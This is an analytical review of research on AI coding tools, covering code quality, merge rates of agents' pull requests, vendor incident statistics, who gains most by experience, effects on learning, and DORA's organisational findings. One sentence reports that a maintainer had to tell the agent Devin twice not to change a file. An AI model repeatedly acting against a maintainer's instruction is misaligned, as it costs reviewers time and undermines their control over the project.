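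The first developers' median time was 30.7% lower with AI, though this comparison was not randomised. The second developers took about as long to extend the AI-assisted code as the other code, and the quality of the result did not differ significantly. Borg and colleagues estimate that any advantage from the earlier use of AI was small at most, and very uncertain. They also found no consistent sign of harm.

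The experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Borg and colleagues had calculated that they needed 128 people in the second phase but got 75, which gave them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.66 standard deviations. If completion times had a standard deviation of two hours, that would be about 80 minutes, and they would have missed a one-hour difference more than 40% of the time. The times were also rough, because nearly half of all participants took breaks and many of them had to estimate how long they had worked.

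In the first phase, the group without AI also had more advanced Java developers and fewer beginners, so its code might have been easier to extend for that reason alone. The researchers adjusted for skill in part of their analysis, but they used a rough three-level rating, which can't capture all the differences in skill.

These results and those of He and colleagues could both be right if AI-assisted code is about as easy to change as other code but developers write far more of it. Borg and colleagues compared solutions to one small task, all of which had to pass the same tests. In He and colleagues' Cursor study, code accumulated for months and developers could build as much as they liked. The tools also differed. Borg and colleagues' participants mostly had autocomplete and chat assistants, while Cursor was already gaining agent features that can change many files at once.

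### Pull requests written by agents

Studies of agents' pull requests offer more recent evidence, but they don't control which tasks are done. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, collected 9,428 pull requests by five agents in 489 popular Python projects, up to November 2025. Reviewers merged 77% of the agents' pull requests that had been closed by then, compared with about 85% for people's pull requests.

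The acceptance rate depends heavily on the project and the type of task. Projects merged about 90% of Codex's pull requests, but its rate fell to 73.5% after the researchers adjusted for differences between projects, presumably because many of its requests went to projects that accept almost everything. The adjusted rate was highest for Claude Code (84%) and lowest for Cognition's Devin (43%), though the gap between Claude Code and Codex could be due to chance. Agents did well on documentation, dependency updates and automated build settings, and less well on new functions and work that required a broad understanding of the project.

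Acceptance of a pull request is a weak measure of code quality, because reviewers reject sound code for other reasons and sometimes accept poor code. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues describe a study in which Peralta and colleagues read 717 pull requests from AI agents. Only 36% of the rejected ones were rejected because the agent had not done the task correctly. Of the merged ones, 15% had needed human feedback or corrections first. The other 85% may have been good enough as they were, or the reviewers may not have looked closely.

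There is some reason to suspect the second explanation. According to the same literature review, Huang and colleagues found more redundant code in agents' pull requests than in people's, but reviewers rarely complained about it. Suppose the furniture company already has a function that calculates sales tax, and an agent writes another one for the new invoices. The invoices will be correct at first, but when the tax rules change, someone will have to update both functions. If they miss one, some sales tax will be wrong.

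He and colleagues found no significant increase in duplicated lines, but their measure would often miss a case like this. SonarQube usually counts a block as duplicated only if it repeats at least ten statements or 100 code elements in a row. A second tax function that does the same job with different code would not count.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with the same number by people, from the same projects and periods. The typical pull request in each group received one comment, but long discussions on a few agent pull requests raised the agents' average to 2.2, compared with 1.5 for people. In one project, a maintainer had to tell the agent Devin twice not to change a file.

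To compare later bugs, the study searched for commits whose messages contained words such as "bug", "fix" or "crash". It traced the lines changed in each one back to the commit that had last touched them, and checked whether that earlier commit came from an agent's or a person's pull request. In all four periods, a smaller share of agents' pull requests than of people's led to bugs traced this way. The difference was statistically significant only in the last period, and even then it was very small.

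This result is mildly reassuring about agents, but the method makes many mistakes. In an earlier test on known bugs, only 39% of the commits it flagged had introduced a bug, and it missed a third of the commits that had. Such errors affect both groups and can hide a real difference between them. The sample also excludes everything that reviewers rejected, so it covers only the agents' work that people accepted.

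The groups also weren't matched by type of task, which could favour the agents. Suppose 2% of documentation changes and 20% of new features cause a bug, whoever writes them. If 60% of the agents' work is documentation and 40% is features, then

agents' bug rate = 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 20% = 9.2%

If 30% of people's changes are to documentation and 70% are to features, their rate is 14.6%. The agents appear much safer, although they are no better at either kind of work.

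Another study, by Popescu and colleagues, covered about 110,000 pull requests and was less favourable to coding agents. According to Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, it found that projects kept less of the code written by agents than of the code written by people, and changed more of the agents' code soon afterwards. Developers may have been repairing bad code, but they may also have used agents for experiments they never meant to keep.

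### Where the 242.7% figure comes from

Vendors' figures for production failures are more alarming. The best known is a 242.7% rise in incidents per pull request, from Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026). The March 2026 analysis uses two years of records from 22,000 developers in about 4,000 teams. Commentators have repeated the number, including Osmani in *Agentic Code Review*. Faros also reported increases in bugs per developer, of 9% in its 2025 report and 54% in the 2026 one. Osmani misreports these two increases as a defect rate per developer that went "from 9% to 54%".

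Faros' *Frequently Asked Questions* defines an incident as an outage, security event or system failure that reaches users. It also corrects the original report, which interprets the ratio as the probability that a merged pull request causes an incident. One pull request can be linked to several incidents, and not every incident comes from the latest change. A company that starts recording minor failures more carefully would also raise its ratio without becoming less reliable.

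Faros compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use, and had no comparison group of teams whose AI use stayed the same. The high-use quarters were probably later in most cases, so the incident figure also includes the effects of anything else that changed, such as growth in customers or a reorganisation. Faros reported a measure only if at least six companies supplied data for it, so the incident figure may come from far fewer than 22,000 developers. It also left out measures that were not significantly correlated with AI use.

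The number is also hard to reconcile with others in the same report. Monthly incidents rose by 57.9%, and merged pull requests per developer rose by 16.2%. If the number of developers stayed the same, then

change in incidents per pull request = 1.579 ÷ 1.162 = 1.36

which is an increase of 36%. For the ratio to rise by 242.7%, the number of pull requests would have had to fall by more than half.

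One possible explanation is that the figures come from different sets of teams. Another is that Faros averaged percentage changes, which gives great weight to teams that started with few incidents. If one team goes from 1 incident per 100 pull requests to 5 and another stays at 20, the average increase is 200%. But if both teams merge the same number of pull requests, their combined rate rises only from 21 to 25 incidents per 200 pull requests, or 19%.

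The average pull request also grew by 51.3%, and Faros did not adjust for this. If the risk of failure is proportional to the number of changed lines, this growth alone would raise incidents per pull request by about half.

Faros has since replaced its 242.7% figure with a much lower one. *The AI code quality mirage* (Faros, 2026), which uses a more recent 12 months of data, reports a 14.5% increase in incidents per pull request. Faros takes this to mean that the quality of individual changes has stabilised. That may be true, but 14.5% is still an increase, and the two reports cover different periods.

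Other companies report similar findings, but their figures are no more rigorous. The engineering software company Cortex found that incidents per pull request rose by about 23%, according to ITPro's *AI is creating more software flaws*. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, compared 320 public pull requests written with AI to 150 written by people, and found 1.7 times as many problems per pull request in those written with AI. The headline of CodeRabbit's *Our new report* presents this as a general fact about AI code, although the company admits that it could not be sure which pull requests were written with AI.

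In a survey of 200 technology leaders by the monitoring company New Relic, summarised by Faros, 94% rated AI-generated code above human code at the time of review, yet 78% reported more production incidents. These answers can be consistent if the code looks tidy but has faults that reviewers miss, or if individual changes are generally sound but there are many more of them.

### Failures per change and total failures

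The number of incidents a company has to deal with depends on two things:

incidents = number of changes × incidents per change

If the furniture company goes from 200 changes a month to 400 and 2% of them still cause an incident, its monthly incidents rise from four to eight, even though its developers are no more careless than before. To stay at four, the company would have to halve its failure rate to 1%.

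At the software company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the share of changes later reversed did not rise. If that share stayed the same, the number of reversals also grew 3.1-fold. At Cortex's customers, pull requests per author rose by 20% and incidents per pull request by 23%, so incidents per author rose by about 48%.

In the newer Faros data, the results depend heavily on the unit of measurement. The first row below is a rough calculation from the growth in incidents per pull request and the 71.8% growth in average pull request size.

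| Measure | Change with greater AI use |
|---|---|
| Incidents per changed line | About −33% |
| Incidents per pull request | +14.5% |
| Incidents per month | +125.4% |

A vendor could cite the first row to argue that AI makes code safer, or the last to argue that it more than doubles the risk. The calculation in the first row assumes that the averages come from similar teams, which is doubtful given the inconsistencies in Faros' earlier report. Counting failures per line also makes AI look safer than it is, because AI tends to use more lines for the same job. Counting them per pull request makes AI look worse than it is when pull requests get bigger.

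Faros reports that the average time to repair an incident rose by 25.8%. Combined with the growth in monthly incidents, this would make the total time in a failed state about 2.8 times as long, if incidents overlapped no more than before.

For a company deciding whether the tools are worthwhile, failures per useful feature would be a better measure than any of these, because the earlier evidence suggests that much of the extra code does not become finished work. If the furniture company doubles its changes and incidents but delivers only 20% more features, incidents per feature rise by 67% (2 ÷ 1.2 = 1.67), even though the failure rate per change stays the same. None of the quality studies directly measures failures per useful feature.

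The evidence most consistently shows an increase in the total burden of problems. Developers with AI produce more code, and the projects and companies studied usually end up with more warnings, complexity or incidents. DORA's surveys also link AI use to greater delivery instability. However, Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer.

It is much less certain whether a given piece of AI-assisted code is worse. The best-controlled comparison, by Borg and colleagues, found no clear difference, and the bug tracing by Mazloomzadeh and colleagues slightly favoured agents. The measures of complexity, redundancy and code retention favour people. An experiment like Borg and colleagues' with current agents, in which developers extend the same codebase for several months, could show whether small weaknesses add up. It would need many more participants, with some working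 without AI throughout.

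## Which kinds of skill change the effect

Most of the results so far are averages over developers who differ a great deal. Suppose the furniture company hires an engineer with 15 years' experience who has never seen its code and has hardly used an agent. Her colleague has two years' experience, but wrote most of the invoice feature and runs agents all day. The new hire would count as more skilled in a study that ranks people by years of work, but her colleague would rank higher in one that counts commits to the project. Programming experience, knowledge of the codebase and practice with AI tools may affect the gains in different ways, and many studies can't separate their effects.

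### Early results that favoured juniors

The first autocomplete studies suggested that these tools help beginners most. Peng and colleagues thought the differences between the freelancers in their study suggested that the tools could help people move into software careers. Junior developers reported the largest gains in a study of Copilot users by Ziegler and colleagues, as described in Raida's *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026). In their company experiments, Cui and colleagues found that less experienced developers were more likely to take up Copilot and gained more from it.

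The experimental result deserves the most weight because the companies assigned access at random, but it is imprecise. The pooled estimate for all developers has a standard error of 10.3 percentage points. If the sample were split into two equally informative halves, the difference between their estimates would have a standard error of about 21 points, so a gap between juniors and seniors would have to reach about 40 points before chance became unlikely to explain it.

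Demirer and colleagues also found that the least active developers had the largest percentage gains with interactive agents. The most active quarter gained more in absolute terms, about 13 commits a week compared with at most about two for the least active quarter. Low GitHub activity is also a poor sign of inexperience, because a veteran who works mainly on private code would have few public commits.

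### Results that favour seniors

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues found the opposite pattern in *Who is using AI to code?* (*Science*, 2026). To measure how much of each developer's code came from AI, rather than just who had access to a tool, they trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions (self-contained blocks of code). Most of their human examples dated from 2018, before capable tools existed. For the AI examples, one language model described each human function in English and another wrote a new function from the description. Given one function of each kind, the classifier picked out the AI one about 96% of the time.

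The study estimated AI use in 5 million functions from over 30 million commits, made between 2019 and 2024 by 160,097 developers in six countries. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of the functions by US developers. The study compared each US developer's commits in quarters of higher and lower AI use, allowing for changes that affected everyone. Going from no AI-written functions to 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits overall and 6.2% more for senior developers, with no statistically significant effect for early-career developers. Yet the newest developers on GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the most experienced.

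Daniotti and colleagues suggest that senior developers interpret AI-written code faster and spot more of its mistakes, but other explanations are possible. If a beginner turns to AI mainly in quarters when she is learning something hard, the difficulty may reduce her commits. The classifier's errors could also contribute, because such errors usually pull an estimate towards zero, and would do so more for beginners if they publish less code. One misclassified function changes the measured AI share by 25 percentage points for someone who wrote four functions in a quarter, but by only one point for someone who wrote 100.

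RDEL's newsletter article *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* describes a study of Cursor's agent by Sarkar, a researcher at the University of Chicago. He compared 24 organisations that had access to Cursor with 8 that did not. Weekly merges rose by 39% after Cursor made the agent its default way of generating code, and the share of code that teams later reversed did not change significantly over the next six months. Developers with 6.6 more years of work experience (one standard deviation) accepted the agent's code 6% more often, even after Sarkar allowed for their role, sector and seniority. With autocomplete, less experienced developers accepted more than experienced ones.

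The 39% gain is an average for organisations. The result by experience covers how often developers accepted the agent's code, which does not show how much they benefited. A beginner who accepts a bad suggestion raises her acceptance rate but loses time later. Experienced developers may also have given the agent clearer requests. LeadDev, a news site for engineering managers, reports that nearly two-thirds of first messages to the agent asked it to write code, and that experienced developers were more likely to ask for an explanation or a plan.

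A larger Anthropic study, from June 2026, rated people's expertise in the task at hand. *Who the Agent Rewards* (2026), an online guide to this research, summarises the results, which cover about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people. The ratings depended on how precisely people gave instructions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or it corrected them. Sessions by people rated as novices met a strict standard of verified success about 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for intermediates and experts. When the work ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code about 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for the others.

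Success rose much more from novice to intermediate than from intermediate to expert, which suggests that a moderate understanding of the problem is enough for most of the benefit. But the expertise ratings and the outcomes came from the same sessions. If an agent misunderstands a clear request and the conversation becomes confused, the person may look less expert than she is. This could explain some of the link between expertise and success.

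### Why the results conflict

*Who the Agent Rewards* proposes that the type of tool explains the conflict. An autocomplete tool supplies knowledge that beginners lack, so they gain most. With an agent, a person has to decide what to build and notice when the result is wrong, which favours experts. Sarkar's finding that the acceptance pattern reversed between the two kinds of tool supports this, but other results don't fit it.

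| Study | Tools | Measure of experience | Outcome | Higher among |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Autocomplete | Experience at work | Pull requests | Juniors |
| Daniotti and colleagues | Tools up to the end of 2024 | Years on GitHub | Commits | Seniors |
| Demirer and colleagues | Interactive agents | Earlier commits | Commits, percentage gain | Less active developers |
| Sarkar | Autocomplete | Years of work | Suggestions accepted | Juniors |
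| Sarkar | Interactive agent | Years of work | Code accepted | Seniors |
| Anthropic | Interactive agent | Expertise in the task | Verified success | People who know the task |

Daniotti and colleagues found larger gains for senior developers, even though their data end before agents became common. Demirer and colleagues studied agents and found larger percentage gains for less active developers. The type of tool may still matter, but it can't fully explain who gains more.

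A low starting level explains much of the second exception, because the ranking reverses when the gain is counted in commits instead of percentages. It doesn't explain the first, because Daniotti and colleagues already report percentages. If seniors make more commits to begin with, their advantage in absolute terms is even larger.

The findings also depend on which outcome is measured. The clearest evidence that experienced people gain more from agents comes from accepted code and successful sessions, and neither measure shows how much more a person produced than they would have without AI. An expert may succeed twice as often as a novice both with and without an agent, in which case the agent has improved both success rates by the same proportion. Cui and colleagues and Daniotti and colleagues both measure output, with tools from overlapping years, but disagree about whether juniors or seniors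 gain more. Cui and colleagues have the stronger design, an experiment, but their estimate is noisy enough that the true difference between juniors and seniors could be small or even reversed.

### Knowledge of the codebase

Someone who knows a codebase well gains less from a tool that finds the relevant code quickly. Suppose the furniture company needs a small change to the tax line on its invoices. The new hire would spend three hours finding the code and one hour changing it. With an agent, she spends an hour and a half reading and correcting its draft, which saves more than 60% of her time. Her colleague knows where the code is and would finish in an hour. With an agent, the colleague spends 10 minutes explaining the company's rules and 55 minutes checking and correcting the draft, which takes five minutes longer than working without it.

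The colleague also knows things that the agent and the new hire don't. For example, a partly returned order keeps the tax rate from the day of sale. If nobody has written this down, the new hire may approve a draft that gets it wrong. She still saves time, but a customer or a reviewer may find the mistake.

METR's first trial is the best evidence that familiarity with a task changes the effect separately from general experience. Becker and colleagues found that AI tools slowed developers more on tasks they knew well. Developers rated their own tasks, so the comparison is largely between tasks done by the same people, whose general experience hardly varied. Daniotti and colleagues and Sarkar can't separate the two, because people with long careers have often also spent longer on their current projects.

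There is less evidence about newcomers to a codebase. *ChatGPT: Friend or Foe* (2026), a small study of people changing unfamiliar code, found that those with AI succeeded more often than those without it. But handing the work to the AI could still fail. One participant who started giving it instructions almost at once, with little guidance, did not finish, while another who planned carefully did very well.

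Teams can pass on some of an expert's knowledge by writing it down for agents and colleagues. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a study of professional developers, found that incomplete checking of AI-written code was associated with a loss of understanding and ownership. It also found that shared team conventions gave developers another way to understand the code. If every feature at the furniture company handles tax in the same place, the new hire knows where to look for it in an agent's code. Conventions help less with an exception that only one person remembers.

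### Practice with the tools

*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* describes AI-assisted development as a learnable skill that senior developers do not always have. This is plausible, since choosing suitable tasks for an agent and checking its work differ from writing code by hand. Showing how quickly people improve with practice is much harder.

Anthropic (2026) looked for a learning curve in a million conversations from February for its *Economic Index* report. On Claude.ai, its consumer service, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation than newer users. The gap was about 3 points between people who asked for the same kind of task, and about 4 points after Anthropic also allowed for the model, type of use and country. Experienced users were more likely to work through a problem with Claude in several steps and less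 likely to hand over the whole task.

The data cover all kinds of conversation, about a third of them coding, and Claude itself judged which ones succeeded. Anthropic also warns that early users may differ from later ones, and that people who got poor results may have left. Suppose 100 people sign up, and half of them succeed in 60% of their conversations and half in 70%, for an average of 65%. If 40 of the first group and 10 of the second give up within six months, the remaining 50 succeed 68% of the time on average, which is 3 points higher even though nobody improved.

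Cursor reports much larger differences between its customers in *Cursor Insights Lab*, its page of usage data. Over four weeks in 2026, the heaviest 10% of users used nearly two-thirds of all tokens, the units of text that AI models process. Among the most engaged users, 86.6% had started a conversation while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users ranked between the middle and the top tenth. People clearly use the same product very differently, but these figures don't measure whether the heaviest users get more done for their time or money.

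Cursor also found that longer conversations with its autonomous agents were more likely to produce a pull request. About a third of single-message conversations produced one, and projects merged 67% of those pull requests. With 12 or more messages, over four-fifths of conversations produced one, and projects merged 59%. A long conversation was therefore roughly twice as likely to end in a merged change. Continuing the conversation may improve the result, or people may continue when the work is going well and give up when the first answer is useless.

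Studies that follow the same people over time give less support to the idea of a long learning curve. Demirer and colleagues found that early Claude Code adopters' gains levelled off and then jumped with a new model. METR had too few experienced Cursor users to settle the question. Better models may also make some skills obsolete, such as the careful wording that older tools needed.

There is even less evidence on training. Accenture trained its developers when it gave them Copilot, and METR gave its participants a short lesson in Cursor, but neither compared trained and untrained users of the same tool. To separate the effect of training from self-selection, a company could give everyone an agent, randomly choose half for a course, and compare the two groups' finished work over the next several months.

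Skill with AI tools may also depend on programming skill. Feng and Yun (2026) found that experienced developers kept control by giving AI detailed instructions, while novices wavered between relying on it too much and avoiding it. A prompting course probably can't teach beginners which details to include.

### When one developer's gain is another's cost

If an agent saves a junior developer three hours but adds an hour to a senior reviewer's work, the team saves two hours of labour. The team may still deliver less if the senior reviewer was already the bottleneck. A study that measures only the junior's output would not detect the drop.

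Asdaque, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding*, examined 22,953 pull requests that 1,719 developers had made with agents for popular GitHub projects. They divided each developer's lifetime commits by the age of her account, then called the lower half less experienced and the upper half more experienced. The less experienced group's pull requests differed in several ways:

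| Measure | Less experienced compared with more experienced |
|---|---|
| Commits per pull request | 2.15 times as many |
| Files changed per pull request | 1.47 times as many |
| Review comments per pull request | 4.52 times as many |
| Time until merged | 5.16 times as long |
| Acceptance rate | 31% lower |

The two groups differed in most categories of work. For documentation, projects accepted 75% of the less experienced group's pull requests and 93% of the more experienced group's. However, the burden on reviewers was sometimes small in absolute terms. For routine chores, reviewers left an average of 0.86 comments on each pull request from the less experienced group and 0.13 on each from the more experienced group.

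Asdaque and colleagues also read the 15 most-commented feature pull requests from less experienced developers. In one, the developer repeatedly committed changes to time limits, apparently because she could not reproduce the project's test environment on her own machine. In another, the feature worked but did not fit the project's existing privacy rules. Both problems came from not knowing the particular project, and an experienced programmer who was new to it might have made the same mistakes.

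The measure of experience makes this problem worse because it counts a veteran with little public code as inexperienced, and someone who opened an account last year and commits constantly with an agent as experienced. Frequent committers are also more likely to be maintainers, whose colleagues may approve their changes quickly. Review could partly explain the higher number of commits, because developers add commits when reviewers ask for corrections. Most importantly, the study has no pull requests written without AI. Newcomers have always needed more help, so without that comparison the study can't show that agents increased the difference between them and experienced developers.

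*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) compares periods before and after an AI tool arrived. GitHub released a limited preview of Copilot in June 2021, with official support for five languages, including Python and JavaScript. Xu and colleagues compared 1,660 Microsoft-owned open-source projects in those languages with 1,095 in others, such as Java and C, from July 2020 to July 2022. They chose Microsoft's projects because its staff were among the few people with access to the preview, although they could not see who used it.

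Projects in the supported languages gained more code, commits and pull requests, and developers made 2.4% more follow-up commits to submitted pull requests. The researchers also followed 1,699 contributors, calling the quarter with the most commits before the preview "core" and the rest "peripheral". Core contributors reviewed 6.5% more pull requests afterwards but made 19% fewer commits. Among the least active peripheral contributors, commits rose by 43.5% and pull requests by 17.7%.

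The paper's title attributes this drop to maintenance, but the extra reviews seem too few to explain it. Suppose a core contributor spends 20 hours a week writing code and 10 reviewing it. Reviewing 6.5% more would take her about 40 minutes a week, or 3% of her coding time. The rest of the drop would have to come from slower reviews or something else.

One possible explanation is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low figures to be followed by more ordinary ones. Two developers might each average 20 commits a month in the long run, but in the year before Copilot one happened to make 30 a month and the other 10. The study would then classify the first as core and the second as peripheral. If both returned to 20 the next year, the core developer's output would fall by a third and the peripheral developer's would double, even if Copilot had no effect.

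A comparison with core contributors in the unsupported languages would remove the effect of regression to the mean, but Xu and colleagues' main equation has no separate term for how those contributors changed. The rise in reviews is more convincing, because regression to the mean would, if anything, have reduced reviewing by the most active people. The study therefore offers some evidence that autocomplete moved a little review work onto experienced developers, but much weaker evidence that it caused their own output to fall by 19%.

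### Learning a new skill with AI

Experienced developers can check an agent's work because they once learned to do it themselves. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people still learn when AI helps them. They recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who had used Python at least weekly for over a year, and randomly assigned them to work with or without an AI assistant. None knew Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming, in which a program starts one job while it waits for another to finish.

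After a warm-up, participants had up to 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, using starter code and a short explanation of the concepts. The AI group had a chat assistant that could see their code and produce the correct solution if asked. All participants then took a quiz without AI, mainly on finding errors, reading code and understanding concepts. The researchers had told them about the quiz but also encouraged them to work as fast as possible.

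The AI group finished in about 23 minutes and the others in about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant, which used up much of the time the assistant might have saved. On the quiz, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group's score was 17 percentage points lower, or about a quarter, though Anthropic describes it as "17% lower" in its summary of the trial. A rough 95% confidence interval for the gap, calculated from the reported effect size, runs from 4 to 30 points. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The group without AI had run into more errors during the task and had to solve them, which may be how they learned.

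The researchers also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 people in the AI group by how they had used it:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
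| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

Weighted by the number of people in each row, the average quiz score was about 33% for the 12 people in the first three rows and about 69% for the 12 in the last three, who scored slightly higher than the group without AI. The people in the last three rows tried to understand the code, yet they were no slower overall, averaging about 23 minutes compared with about 24 for those in the first three, and only the people who fully delegated the work to AI were clearly faster.

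Participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who understood the concepts quickly may have asked better questions, so asking for explanations may not help everyone keep learning. The best score also comes from only two people. To test the usage patterns properly, researchers would have to assign them at random, for instance by giving some participants an assistant that explains concepts but doesn't write code.

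Because participants took the quiz minutes after the task, the trial also can't show what happens to skill over months or years. Those who had delegated might catch up the next time they used Trio, or they might delegate again and fall further behind. The trial didn't test whether a higher quiz score makes someone better at supervising AI on real work. It used a chat assistant rather than a coding agent, but *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents also improved productivity and harmed understanding.

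Developers surveyed in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) described working habits that could slow learning. They said that when they worked with AI, they read less documentation, stepped through code with a debugger less often, learned fewer new languages and lost track more often of what their code was supposed to do. They also said they fixed about as many bugs as before, so AI may be finding more of the causes for them. These are perceptions, and reading less documentation is no loss if a developer learns the same thing from an assistant.

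*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why better evidence is scarce. Controlled studies can test what people learn, but not on the scale of ordinary work. Usage records cover work on that scale, but they show only what people do with the skills they already have. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding skills across the profession.

Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, tries to bridge this gap by following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming practice and contest website that does not enforce limits on AI, from 2018 to 2025. Two users can produce equally good work there even if one uses AI to practise more effectively and the other uses it to avoid practice. Yao therefore linked the users to the entry lists of two major competitions that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. The results were consistent with the qualifying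 rounds admitting people who had used AI to support their practice and excluding those who had used it as a substitute. However, the users chose how to practise, and people aiming for an AI-free competition have a stronger reason than most employees to keep their unaided skills.

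## Organisational conditions that affect delivery

Two developers with the same skills can get different results from the same agent, depending on how their work is organised. Suppose one team at the furniture company can test and deploy a change in 20 minutes, while another shares a monthly release with four other teams. If an agent saves each developer a day of coding, the first team's customers get the feature a day sooner, but the second team's may still have to wait for the same monthly release. Much of the research on such conditions comes from DORA's surveys, which are large but can't establish causation.

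### How DORA's survey works

DORA ran its 2025 survey from 13 June to 21 July and received answers from nearly 5,000 technology professionals. It recruited them through blogs, email and social media, and used survey panels to reach groups that these channels tend to miss. Each person got one of four versions at random, each covering a different topic in depth. The researchers also interviewed 78 people, 76 of them in the United States.

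The survey measures AI adoption by asking how much people rely on AI at work, how much they trust its output, and how often they turn to it when they have a problem to solve. The researchers then draw a diagram of which factors they think influence others. Experience, for example, might affect both how much someone uses AI and how effective they are, so the analysis has to adjust for it. Adjusting for such factors lets the researchers compare people who seem alike in their traits, surroundings and ways of working but differ in AI adoption.

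DORA reports the differences in standard deviations. An estimate of 0.1 for throughput would mean that someone whose AI adoption is one standard deviation higher reports throughput 0.1 standard deviations higher. If the answers follow a bell curve, that is a move from the 50th percentile to the 54th. The scale on DORA's chart of ten outcomes stops at 0.2, which would be a move to the 58th percentile, so even the strongest associations are modest.

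About 90% of respondents used AI at work, so the survey mostly compares heavier users with lighter ones. It also reflects the tools of mid-2025, when most respondents used chatbots and autocomplete far more than agents, and about 61% never let an AI tool work in the background without direct oversight.

### From lower throughput to higher throughput

In its 2024 survey, DORA estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower delivery throughput and 7.2% higher delivery instability. In 2025, higher adoption was associated with higher throughput but still with higher instability. Heavier users also reported better products and more time on valuable work, neither of which was true in 2024.

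DORA's 2024 and 2025 results are not directly comparable, although they look like a recovery. The surveys did not follow the same people, and DORA designed a new measure of AI adoption for 2025. It also reported the 2024 results as percentages and the 2025 results in standard deviations, so the size of the change cannot be calculated. Only the direction of the association between AI adoption and throughput clearly changed, and the 2024 estimate was small.

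DORA suggests that tools improved and that people and teams learned to use them, but says its survey can't explain why throughput changed and instability did not. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget he was not surprised that throughput changed first, because companies always feel pressure to move faster and stability tends to come second. If he is right, instability should fall in later surveys, but the 2025 survey still appears to be the latest annual one. Harvey (2026) presented its findings again in *AI is an Amplifier*, a talk at the QCon London conference.

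DORA found no evidence that unstable delivery did less damage among heavier AI users. Instability was still associated with worse products and more burnout. DORA was testing the argument that instability matters less when AI helps a team repair its mistakes quickly.

AI adoption had no clear association with burnout or friction (obstacles to a person's work). Rising expectations may be one reason. A developer told DORA's interviewers that managers had begun to expect more features in less time, which would cancel out any relief from AI.

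### Seven conditions

DORA started with 15 practices that might change how much a team benefits from AI and kept the seven with substantial evidence of a link. The table shows what DORA asked about each practice and how the results of heavier AI use differed where that practice was stronger.

| Condition | What the questions cover | Where the condition is stronger, heavier AI use goes with |
|---|---|---|
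| Clear AI policy | Whether the company expects AI use, supports experiments, makes clear which tools it permits and has a policy that applies to the respondent | Greater individual effectiveness, better organisational performance and less friction; less certainly, higher throughput |
| Healthy data | Whether internal data are good, easy to reach and in one place | Better organisational performance |
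| AI access to internal data | Whether AI tools can use company information, and how often people use them with it | Greater individual effectiveness and better code |
| Version control | How often people commit changes and how often they undo them | Greater individual effectiveness (frequent commits) and better team performance (frequent undoing) |
| Small batches | Lines per commit, changes per release and time per task | Better products and less friction, but a smaller gain in individual effectiveness |
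| User focus | Whether users' experience is the top priority | Better team performance |
| Internal platform | How many of 12 good features the company's shared development tools have | Better organisational performance, but more friction |

Some of these links are easy to believe. One interviewee had put off trying AI because he was unsure how his team and managers would view it, and his company's policy dealt mainly with client confidentiality. A clearer policy might have let him start sooner. Working in small batches also makes sense because small changes are easier to review and undo. DORA thinks developers in teams that work this way feel a smaller personal gain from AI because much of what makes developers feel effective is producing a lot of code quickly.

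Only one of the seven conditions, a clear AI policy, has a reported link with delivery throughput, and that link is among the less certain results. None has a reported link with delivery instability, so the survey does not support adopting them to make faster releases safer. DORA even found that internal platforms are associated with slightly more instability, which it considers a manageable trade-off for faster experiments and better overall performance.

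The questions also partly measure AI use. DORA says that the policy condition concerns clarity, not content, but a company with a clear ban on AI would score badly on two of the four policy questions. Two of the four questions about internal data measure how often people put company information into AI tools or use the tools to retrieve it. People who do this often are heavy users, so the result may partly mean that the heaviest users report the largest gains.

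### Testing the amplifier claim

DORA summarises its findings by calling AI an amplifier that magnifies both the strengths of good organisations and the dysfunctions of struggling ones. A simple equation for this claim is

outcome = a + b·AI + c·condition + d·(AI × condition)

so that one more unit of AI adoption changes the outcome by b + d·condition. Suppose b and d are both 0.1, and the condition is the quality of the internal platform, with zero as the average. At an average company, more AI goes with a gain of 0.1. At a company two standard deviations above average the gain is 0.3, and at one two standard deviations below average it becomes a loss of 0.1.

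DORA's results give stronger support to the claim that AI helps strong companies than to the claim that it harms weak ones. For most conditions, the lowest-scoring companies showed no clear benefit from AI, which is not evidence of harm. The main exception is user focus. Teams that paid little attention to their users performed worse with heavier AI use, possibly because they built more of what users didn't want. The associations with organisational performance, by contrast, suggest that weak companies mostly miss out on the gains.

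Some of the links may be due to chance. If DORA tested 15 practices against ten outcomes, there were 150 possible links. The report uses 89% intervals. If the only requirement for listing a link was that its interval excluded zero, about 16 would qualify even if none were real, and the table lists 15. DORA says it is highly certain of most of these links, so its standard was probably stricter, but a new sample would test them better than further analysis of this one.

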